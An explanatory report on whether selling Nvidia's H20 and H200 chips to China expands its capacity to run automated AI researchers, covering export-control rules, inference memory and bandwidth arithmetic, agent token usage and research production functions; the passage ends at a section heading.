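# Inference chips, automated AI researchers and the debate over selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China

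## Training, inference and the chips at issue

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to limit the training of large AI models. A newer argument concerns the chips that run trained models. If AI systems can do AI research, then a country's supply of chips to run them limits how many automated researchers it can have. In 2025 the US government twice agreed to let Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, sell China chips well suited to running models. It agreed to sales of the H20 in the summer and the much more powerful H200 in December. By this argument, the sales would give the United States' main competitor more automated AI researchers.

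The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes the point conditionally. To the extent that AI speeds up AI research, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a lead in the total computing power available for running models could be the key to a lead in the models themselves. The argument needs five things to be true:

1. A country's chips set how many copies of an AI researcher it can run at once.
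2. More copies mean faster research.
3. The H20 and the H200 are good chips for running copies.
4. China could not have obtained equal capacity some other way, whether from its own factories, from smugglers or from rented data centres abroad.
5. US export rules, built around the processing power that training needs, do not measure the capacity to run copies.

Most of these claims are matters of degree. The less extra copies help research, for example, the less the sales matter. The claim about the export rules is different, because a gap in the law is worth closing only if something important can get through it.

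### Training and inference

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model. A chatbot's reply to a question is inference, and so is all the work of an AI agent that spends hours writing code, launching experiments and reading the results.

Training and inference overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the developer's software then adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that worked. Developers also run existing models to write synthetic text for training new ones. In an earlier report, written when Chinese companies had some 1.3 million H20s on order, IFP cited both practices as evidence that inference chips had become critical to developing frontier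 models as well as to serving customers. A chip that is poorly suited to updating parameters can therefore still help a training programme.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. Through both stages, the system keeps a key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Each running copy of the model has its own KV cache, which grows with the length of its context.

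The stages strain different parts of the chip. The chip stores a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory packaged beside the processor, and must move them to the processor before using them. Memory bandwidth, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s), is how fast it can move them.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Generating one token requires roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations. An H200 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. Reading the 70 gigabytes from memory at 4.8 TB/s takes 14.6 milliseconds, which leaves the processor idle more than 99% of the time. An H20 can perform only 296 trillion operations a second, so its arithmetic takes 0.47 milliseconds, but reading from memory still takes far longer, at 17.5 milliseconds. The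 H20 can therefore produce about 57 tokens a second to the H200's 69, or 17% fewer, with 85% less processing power.

Prefill reverses the picture. If the input is a document of 10,000 tokens, the chip can fetch the parameters once and apply them to all 10,000, which comes to 1,400 trillion operations. Now the H200 needs 0.7 seconds and the H20 4.7, while the memory traffic is still a matter of milliseconds. Training resembles prefill in this respect: the text already exists, so the chip can work on all of its tokens together, and on many documents at a time. Processing power sets the pace. (All these figures are ceilings, and real systems fall short of them.)

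Operators usually batch requests, so that a single pass through the parameters yields a token for each. In the example, ignoring the KV caches, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory traffic at about 37 simultaneous requests on an H20 and about 206 on an H200. Beyond 37, the H20's limited processing power begins to slow it down. KV caches make memory bandwidth matter more, because requests with different contexts cannot share a cache and each one adds memory traffic. With long contexts, that traffic can exceed the traffic from reading the parameters.

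The KV caches also take up memory. IFP gives the example of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of this size. On an H100, the H200's predecessor, the model's parameters leave so little memory for KV caches that the chip can batch only a few requests. The H200's larger memory doubles the throughput. Decode is usually, though not always, limited by memory, and this should hold for long-running research agents because their contexts are long. An agent that reads a lot and writes little would depend more on prefill.

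### Total processing performance

The export rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate step, the basic step of a neural network's arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The H20 performs 148 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, or 296 trillion operations, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 because it contains the same processor and the formula does not include memory.

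Multiplying by the bit length is meant to put different number formats on one scale. A chip generally does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the product stays the same. This pattern doesn't hold for the B300, the flagship of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200. The B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and the rules count whichever format gives the highest TPP. Its TPP is therefore about 56,000, rather than the 36,000 its 8-bit speed would give. At the end of 2025, IFP knew of no frontier company that was training large models in a way that used the extra 4-bit speed, so the higher number overstated the chip's training performance at that time.

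### How the rules produced the H800 and the H20

The first controls came in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but had slower links to other chips. It also had less capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which matters in scientific simulation but hardly at all in AI. By IFP's count, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s for its models. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how its engineers optimised their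 software to make up for the slower links.

BIS closed this opening in October 2023 with a second rule, also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped link speed as a criterion and controlled any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. For weaker chips, it added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It controlled chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

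Nvidia responded with the H20, which falls just under the new limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just short of 2,400. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have subjected it to the controls. Nvidia met the limits by removing 85% of the H100's processing power. It had no reason to reduce the memory, and the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100.

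IFP says the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 for inference. That margin is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, 4.0 to 3.35 TB/s, which suggests that it describes decode. On a long prefill, the H20 would be nearly seven times slower than the H100.

### The chips compared

The table covers the Nvidia chips in the debate and the Ascend 910C, the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei. The B30A is a version of the B300 that Nvidia proposed for China, with about half its performance. The memory sizes and the bandwidths of the H20 and H100 are commonly cited specifications. The other figures follow from IFP's numbers and McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

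| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Legal status for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | US licence needed, case-by-case review |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | US licence needed, case-by-case review; China barred imports in 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | US licence needed, case-by-case review; Chinese import licence also needed |
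| B30A | about 2,250 | about 28,000 | 144 | 4.0 | US licence needed, presumption of denial |
| B300 | 4,500 | about 56,000 | 288 | 8.0 | US licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | about 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 | Chinese product |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets out which chip exports get case-by-case review and which face a presumption of denial. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, and the exporter must meet further conditions. A US licence is not enough to get an H200 into China, because China also reviews H200 imports case by case, as James reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In November, Nvidia stopped shipping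 Hopper chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth there under licence in a single quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Blackwell chips are present in China, even though shipping them there requires a licence that BIS presumes it will refuse. Stan's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) reported that B300s were still on offer on Shenzhen's grey market in late November. President Trump said the same month that he would permit Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once Nvidia had something better, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, BIS imposed a licence requirement on large rentals of this kind, in a rule summarised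 in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The B300's lead over the H20 and H200 is much larger in processing power than in memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Its memory bandwidth is only twice the H20's and 1.7 times the H200's. The gap is narrower still per dollar, because a B300 costs far more. IFP finds that, per dollar, the H200 offers about the same memory bandwidth as the B300 and 70% of its 8-bit processing power.

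Huawei's 910C has about five times the H20's processing power and four-fifths of its bandwidth, according to the chips' specifications, so a Chinese laboratory would rather train on the Huawei chip and decode on the Nvidia one. But the specifications overstate the 910C's performance. McGuire writes that DeepSeek's researchers concluded it performs 60% as well as an H100, while its TPP would imply roughly 75%.

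Single-chip figures also leave out the links between chips. Large models run across many chips at once, and Nvidia sells Blackwells in groups of 72 joined by very fast links, but H200s in groups of eight. Nvidia advertises thirty times the H200's inference performance for these Blackwell systems. IFP objects that this figure compares 4-bit arithmetic with 8-bit, is based on a workload that needs tight links among many chips, and leaves out price. After correcting for this, IFP finds that the two chips offer similar performance per dollar for many workloads. But it expects an H200 to be 2.5 to 5 times worse value for running a large mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its parameters for each token) at ordinary commercial speeds. That range comes from unnamed industry experts, and IFP was arguing against the sale, so it had an incentive to find the H200 strong. It is still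 plausible that the H200 is competitive when each copy of a model can generate tokens slowly but falls behind when each copy has to be fast.

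## How chips convert into running researchers

To a first approximation, a chip's memory determines how many AI researchers it can run, and how fast. Each researcher copy is a running instance of a model with its own task and context. Copies on the same server share the parameters but not their KV caches, so two divisions give an estimate:

copies = (memory − size of the model) ÷ cache per copy

tokens per second for each copy = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of the model + all the caches)

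The second formula holds because each decode step reads the parameters and every cache once, and all the copies wait until those reads finish.

### A worked example

For example, a server with eight H20s could run 56 copies of a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 200 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The parameters fill 200 GB of the server's 768 GB of memory. The remaining 568 GB is enough for 56 copies if each copy needs a 10 GB cache. To generate one token for every copy, the server reads 200 GB of parameters and 560 GB of caches. At a combined bandwidth of 32 TB/s this takes about 24 milliseconds, so each copy produces about 42 tokens a second.

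| Eight-chip server | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, whole server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 | 26.8 | 44 | 42 | 1,840 |
| H20 | 768 | 32.0 | 56 | 42 | 2,360 |
| H200 | 1,128 | 38.4 | 92 | 34 | 3,150 |

The H200 server's total output is 1.3 times the H20 server's, although its TPP is 6.7 times as high. Most of the H200's extra memory is used to run more copies, and each copy runs more slowly because the server has more caches to read. An operator who preferred speed could limit the H200 server to 56 copies, each running at about 50 tokens a second.

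Some H20s come even closer to the H200. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from LMSYS, a research group that works on inference software, describes servers built with a 141 GB version of the H20. Its comparison with the B300 implies that this version has a memory bandwidth of about 4.8 TB/s. The chip therefore combines the H200's memory with the H20's processor, and in this example it would run the same 92 copies at the same speed as an H200.

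A cache of 10 GB is about right for an agent at work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, over about 4,300 sessions. At the median step, the agent had 119,000 tokens in its context. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts the cache of a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 at 70 kilobytes per token, so 119,000 tokens would take up 8.3 GB.

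Liu, who works at the Chinese insurer Taikang, also gives a fuller version of the formula for copies, which subtracts the memory the software needs and accounts for how the chips divide the caches. Liu analyses 16 H20s running a 671-billion-parameter model with contexts of about 8,000 tokens. In one common arrangement, every chip has to store every copy's cache, and the 16 chips can handle about 70 requests at once. If each chip stores only the caches of its own requests, the limit rises to about 644. Liu calculated these limits and has yet to test them on a running system, but they mean that changing the software could increase the number of copies more than replacing H20s with H200s.

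### From ceilings to measurements

The speeds in the example are upper limits. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares a theoretical model of inference with 111 benchmark runs. Real systems reached about 30% of their nominal memory bandwidth once delays between chips were included. At that rate, each copy on the H20 server would produce about 12 tokens a second instead of 42.

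Operators can recover most of this with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI finds that this can triple decode speed. But checking takes processing power, which the H20 has little of. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on H20 servers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Drafting more tokens at a time raised output by 21% when a chip handled one request, but reduced it by 18% when the chip handled 32.

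Ant Group's servers also show that running each copy faster means running fewer copies. The company runs DeepSeek-R1 at three speeds. At the slowest, each H20 handles 48 requests at once and produces 714 tokens a second in total, or about 15 per request. At the middle speed, it handles 32 requests at about 21 tokens a second each, and at the fastest, 12 requests at about 35. Going from the slowest speed to the fastest makes each copy a little over twice as fast, but cuts the number of copies by three-quarters and total output by 41%.

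These tests used inputs of about 4,000 tokens, far shorter than an agent's context, and the H20 does poorly with short contexts. Each of Ant Group's eight-chip servers produced 5,700 tokens a second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 from each server of eight H100s, which have less memory bandwidth than H20s. The results are not directly comparable, because the H100 test used a larger cluster and inputs half as long. But one would still expect the H100 to be faster here, because short contexts need only small caches, which leave room for very large batches, and with large batches the H20's processing speed becomes the limit.

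In *Ban the H20*, Somala cited the chip's 20% speed advantage over the H100 in early 2025 as a reason to stop sales to China. That advantage holds only while memory is the bottleneck, and agents can read enough to shift the bottleneck to the processor.

### The cost of reading

If the copies in the example have to read a million tokens of new material, they need 400,000 trillion operations, at two operations per parameter per token. At half of peak computing speed, this would take an H20 server about 340 seconds and an H200 server about 50.

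Research agents read a lot of papers, code, error messages and experiment logs. In Zhu and colleagues' records, the models took in 294 tokens for every token they wrote. If the H20 server had to process all of that input from scratch, this would take up nearly all its time, and the 56 copies running on it would together write about 10 tokens a second.

Prefix caching prevents this. Most of what an agent takes in at each step is its own earlier context, so the server can keep the KV cache from the previous step and run prefill only on what is new. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from caches. Other records of coding agents look similar:

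- *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) reports 260 cached tokens read for every token written.
- *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, in which the median request had 68,000 tokens of context, about 63,000 of them cached, and produced 247 tokens of output.
- *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found a lower rate, 86.4%, for a model that a company ran on its own servers.

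Even with 95.7% of the input cached, Zhu and colleagues' agents still processed about 12.5 fresh tokens for each token they wrote. On the dense model in the example, that much reading would take an H20 server ten times as long as the writing. The H20 server's total output would fall from 2,360 tokens a second to about 215, and the H200 server's from 3,150 to about 1,050. The H200's lead would grow from 1.3 times to 4.9. (This ignores the extra arithmetic that long contexts require, which would widen the lead further.)

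Most of this reading was avoidable. Text that the servers had already processed but no longer had cached accounted for 3.8 times as many tokens as new text. Most of these cache misses happened because a developer took so long to reply that the server had discarded the cache. A researcher copy working unattended would avoid those misses, but it could still lose its cache while waiting for experiments. Tool calls of more than a minute made up 4% of the calls that Zhu and colleagues recorded but 85% of the time spent on tool calls. Without any cache misses, agents would read about 2.6 fresh tokens for each token they wrote, and the H200's lead in the example would be 2.9 times.

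A company that owns both H20s and H200s can give each chip the work that suits it. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a system that used 32 H200s to read long inputs and 64 H20s for the remaining work had 54% more throughput than one with 96 H20s. Much of that gain came from the mixed system's higher cost, and at equal cost the gain was about 15%. H20s are therefore worth most to a buyer who already has some stronger chips.

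### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few groups of parameters, called experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on the model.

This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the server still has to store every expert. It saves little memory traffic either when there are many copies. Different copies need different experts, and together they need most of them. If a layer has E experts, each token uses k of them and B copies run at once, Liu gives the expected share of experts that the server must read at each step as:

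1 − (1 − k/E)^B

With 256 experts, 8 per token and 64 copies, the server reads 87% of the experts from memory but does only a small part of the arithmetic that a dense model of that size would need.

The mixture-of-experts model in Liu's analysis is close to ideal for the H20, which has plenty of memory but a weak processor. The processor becomes the bottleneck at about 670 simultaneous requests, compared with 37 for a dense model with small caches. Including the arithmetic for 8,000-token contexts lowers the 670 to about 225. If every chip stores every cache, the 16 H20s run out of memory at 70 requests, before their processors become the bottleneck.

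Reading input also takes less server time. LMSYS measured a million-token prefill on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 43.7 seconds on four H20 servers, or about 175 seconds of work for one server. That is half the time in the dense example, though the model has eight times as many parameters.

The table applies Zhu and colleagues' proportions of reading to the 200-billion-parameter model, first as a dense model and then as a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token. It assumes that the server alternates between reading (prefill) at half its peak computing power and writing (decode) at its full nominal memory bandwidth.

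| Model and caching | New tokens read per token written | H20 server, tokens written per second | H200 server, tokens written per second | H200's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, writing only | 0 | 2,360 | 3,150 | 1.3 times |
| Dense, no cache misses | 2.6 | 770 | 2,230 | 2.9 times |
| Dense, cache misses as recorded | 12.5 | 215 | 1,050 | 4.9 times |
| Mixture of experts, no cache misses | 2.6 | 1,950 | 3,030 | 1.6 times |
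| Mixture of experts, cache misses as recorded | 12.5 | 1,180 | 2,630 | 2.2 times |

For running research agents on the kind of model Chinese companies build, one H200 is equivalent to perhaps two H20s. That advantage is larger than the difference in the chips' memory but much smaller than the 6.7 to 1 ratio of their TPP ratings.

### Smaller caches

The cache per copy has changed faster than anything else in the calculation. Liu puts it at 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 10% as much cache as V3.2 for a context of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September report on a smaller model, gives a main cache of 890 bytes per token. At that rate, an agent with 119,000 tokens of history needs about 0.1 GB, compared with 8.3 GB on V3.2. DeepSeek says it did this work because long-running agents are spreading. It also designed the smaller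 model to use 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing.

The gains show up on H20s in use. LMSYS compressed both the parameters and the cache of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which let servers hold four to ten times as many tokens of context, depending on how they divided the model. On a cluster of 32 H20s with 141 GB each, the final system could run four copies per chip with a million tokens of context each, at about 44 tokens a second. That makes 128 copies of a model which DeepSeek placed three to six months behind the best American ones when it was released, running on chips that Nvidia designed to fall under the export limits. (The figure covers writing only. LMSYS used separate servers for reading.)

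Some savings in memory traffic don't make room for more copies. With sparse attention, a model reads only selected parts of its context for each token. Liu calculates that this would cut the time spent reading caches on the 16 H20s from 9.2 milliseconds per step to 2.3. But the limit would stay at 70 requests, because the server must keep the whole cache in case a later token needs it.

Smaller caches increase an H20's output, but they increase an H200's by more. If the caches in the dense example shrank to 0.1 GB, an H20 server would have memory for more than 5,000 copies but far too little processing power to run them. Processing power would cap its total output at about 5,900 tokens a second, against 39,600 for the H200 server, giving the H200 its full 6.7-fold lead. Somala made a similar point in 2025 about an earlier DeepSeek technique for compressing caches. The technique made processing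 power more of a limit at short and medium contexts, which helped China's older chips in absolute terms but widened the advantage of newer ones. At very long contexts, memory remained the bottleneck.

The H20's value relative to the H200 thus depends on the model and how it is used. Sparser models raise it, while smaller caches and heavier reading lower it.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known estimate of how many automated researchers a company could run comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, forecasts the number using the same method as the worked example. Both the model and the chip in the forecast are hypothetical.

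Dean imagines an inference chip for 2027 with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. The model it runs has the equivalent of 10 trillion dense parameters at 4 bits each, which take up 5 TB. Setting aside 1.8 TB for other purposes leaves 11 TB for caches. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, Dean puts the limit at 440 copies per chip, which implies a 25 GB cache for each. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies. To generate one token for every copy, a chip would read all 16 TB of parameters and caches, so each copy would produce 45 tokens a second.

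At the other extreme, an operator could spread each model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. The ten chips would have 7,200 TB/s of bandwidth and only 5.3 TB to read at each step, so each copy would produce about 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies, and total output would fall by 93%.

Dean expects a leading company to choose something in between. In the first quarter of 2027 it would devote 6% of its computing power, or about 4,000 of the hypothetical chips, to running researchers. Those chips would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, which Dean equates to about 20 times the speed of human thought. By the last quarter the company would run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, partly because it would have learned to get the same ability from a model a fifth of the size.

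Compared with what was known by late 2026, the chip is the least speculative of these inputs. Nvidia already sells something like it, though as a rack of 72 Blackwell chips rather than a single device. Epoch AI gives a GB200 rack 13.4 TB of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth, and a GB300 rack 20.7 TB and the same bandwidth. By its count, Nvidia had sold about 48,000 such racks by the end of 2025. About 5,000 of them would match the combined bandwidth of Dean's 4,000 chips.

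Dean's contexts look too short. The median in Zhu and colleagues' records is six times as long, and at that length, with everything else unchanged, the thousand chips would hold about 74,000 copies instead of 440,000. But Dean's caches look too large. At 1.25 megabytes per token, they are 18 times Liu's figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 and more than a thousand times the figure for V4.1-Flash. Both models are much smaller than the one in the forecast, and American companies do not publish their models' designs, but compression on anything like this scale would more than make up for the longer contexts.

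Dean's speed of 230 tokens a second is further from current practice. In spot checks in spring 2026, Epoch AI found leading models running at 30 to 60 tokens a second, and Zhu and colleagues measured medians of 47 for Claude and 34 for Codex. Dean's figure is technically possible. LMSYS got 271 tokens a second from a server of eight H20s and cites 384 for B300s, both on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, but these servers were handling a single request. Companies choose to run more copies at lower speed, presumably because customers will not pay enough for faster ones. A company that used the copies for its own research might choose to run fewer at higher speed.

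### World token supply

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's supply of tokens gives a sense of scale. It covers the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It supposes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at no less than 35 tokens a second per user. The answer depends heavily on how much the model reads for each 1,000 tokens it writes:

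| Tokens read per 1,000 written | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Even the lowest figure amounts to 14 million copies running at once at 35 tokens a second each. That figure is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange in which the model reads the whole input from scratch. With prefix caching, an agent with a 128,000-token context would need far less prefill.

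Dean's 300,000 copies would together produce 69 million tokens a second, about a seventh of the lowest figure, although from a much larger model. So there is already several times the hardware needed to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model like Kimi K2.6. Most of that hardware is in use, so a company that moves chips to research has to turn customers away. Epoch AI estimates potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows 3.4-fold.

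### What a copy is worth in human terms

A copy is a stream of tokens, and converting tokens into human labour is the weakest step in the calculation. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, uses two methods. The first takes people to think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to the work of 80 million people by the first method and 2.4 to 24 million by the second. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

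The interval is that wide mostly because the conversion is uncertain, rather than the chips. Other estimates fall inside it but don't narrow it much. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses prices to estimate that an H100 does an hour of expert labour in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. A server of eight H100s would then do 48 human workdays of work every 24 hours. Epoch AI's median implies about 117. The H100 server in the worked example, generating text constantly, would do between 20 and 200 at the token counts from METR's tasks.

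At the same token counts, the H20 server produces 25 to 255 workdays a day and the H200 server 34 to 340. Including reading, for the dense model and the cache misses that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the ranges fall to 2 to 23 for the H20 server and 11 to 114 for the H200 server. The uncertainty about tokens per task is larger than the difference between the chips, but it affects both equally and does not change their ratio.

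Token counts also vary between models that do the same job. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* describes a company that used Claude Opus for one period and GLM, a Chinese model, for another. The two delivered similar amounts of code, but Claude Opus wrote four times as many tokens, because it reasoned at greater length and often rewrote whole files. A country whose models need fewer tokens for the same work gets more research from each chip. (The study compares the amount of code, which is not the same as its value.)

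Failed attempts increase the computing needed for each success. If software can check the results, a copy that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs ten. Repeated attempts work for tasks such as making a program run faster, where a test can pick out the good ones, but work badly for choosing a research direction, because someone has to judge the result, and that may be harder than making the attempt.

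OpenAI's current practice shows that a running copy of a model is still far from equivalent to a researcher. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI describes its current system as an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

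The figure of 3.1 measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. As long as agents depend on people in these ways, a company that doubles the number of copies it runs without adding people to direct them will get less than twice the work.

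## Whether more copies mean faster research

In early 2025, Somala argued that even a small lead in inference capacity could grow into a decisive lead in AI. More inference chips would let more research agents work in parallel and explore more ideas, and their early breakthroughs would make the agents better at finding the next ones.

A formula from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, shows where the compounding comes from:

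copies = A × K ÷ c

Here K is the computing power available for inference, c is the amount one copy needed when the AI researcher was first built, and A is how much better the algorithms have become since. If the copies' research doubles A, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and those copies then work on the next improvement.

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments. Someone with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and that takes the same scarce chips. Somala accepted that research agents need training compute to run the experiments they propose. If a country gets more copies but no more compute for experiments, the copies may spend much of their time waiting for results.

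### Labour and experiment compute

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function:

R = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the rate of progress, L is research labour (people and copies together) and C is experiment compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if σ is below 1, compute limits progress however much labour is added. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes L^a × C^(1−a), known as the Cobb-Douglas function.

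If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays fixed, ten times the labour gives √10, or about 3.2, times the progress in the Cobb-Douglas case. At ρ = −1, it gives 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8, times the progress. More labour shrinks only the 0.5/10 term, so at this value of ρ no amount of labour can more than double progress.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 900 times | Ceiling |
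|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 35 | 300 | none |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even these figures may be too high, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for this. If doubling research effort raised progress by only 41%, for example, the Cobb-Douglas figure for ten times the labour would fall from 3.2 to 1.8. The model leaves out experiment compute, and its author warns that it therefore can't show when a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion.

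Somala's compounding also depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu work out when automated research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, it would do so as long as new ideas don't become hard to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it would do so only if each improvement made the next so much easier that even a fixed team of humans could produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

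### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, conducted the interviews in March 2024. It asked the researchers to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give the company 900 times the labour.

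The researchers thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. In the equal-weights example, 900 times the labour gives this range when σ is between 0.5 and about 0.93. Their guesses therefore imply that extra labour would speed up research, but that limited compute would reduce the gain.

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The researchers expected bigger gains on small experiments, where writing the code takes longer than running it. Copies could also catch subtle bugs, stop failing runs early and choose better experiments, although the researchers disagreed about how much that would help. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular purpose, uses so little compute that one researcher thought it was limited by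 talent rather than compute.

The scenario gave the company enough additional compute to run all the copies, so the copies took nothing away from experiments. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to divide them between the two. But buying H20s would come close to the scenario, because it would add a lot of capacity to run copies and only a little for experiments.

The five interviewees are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. It describes their views as most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place before companies began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, which changed the typical experiment.

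### Estimates from company data

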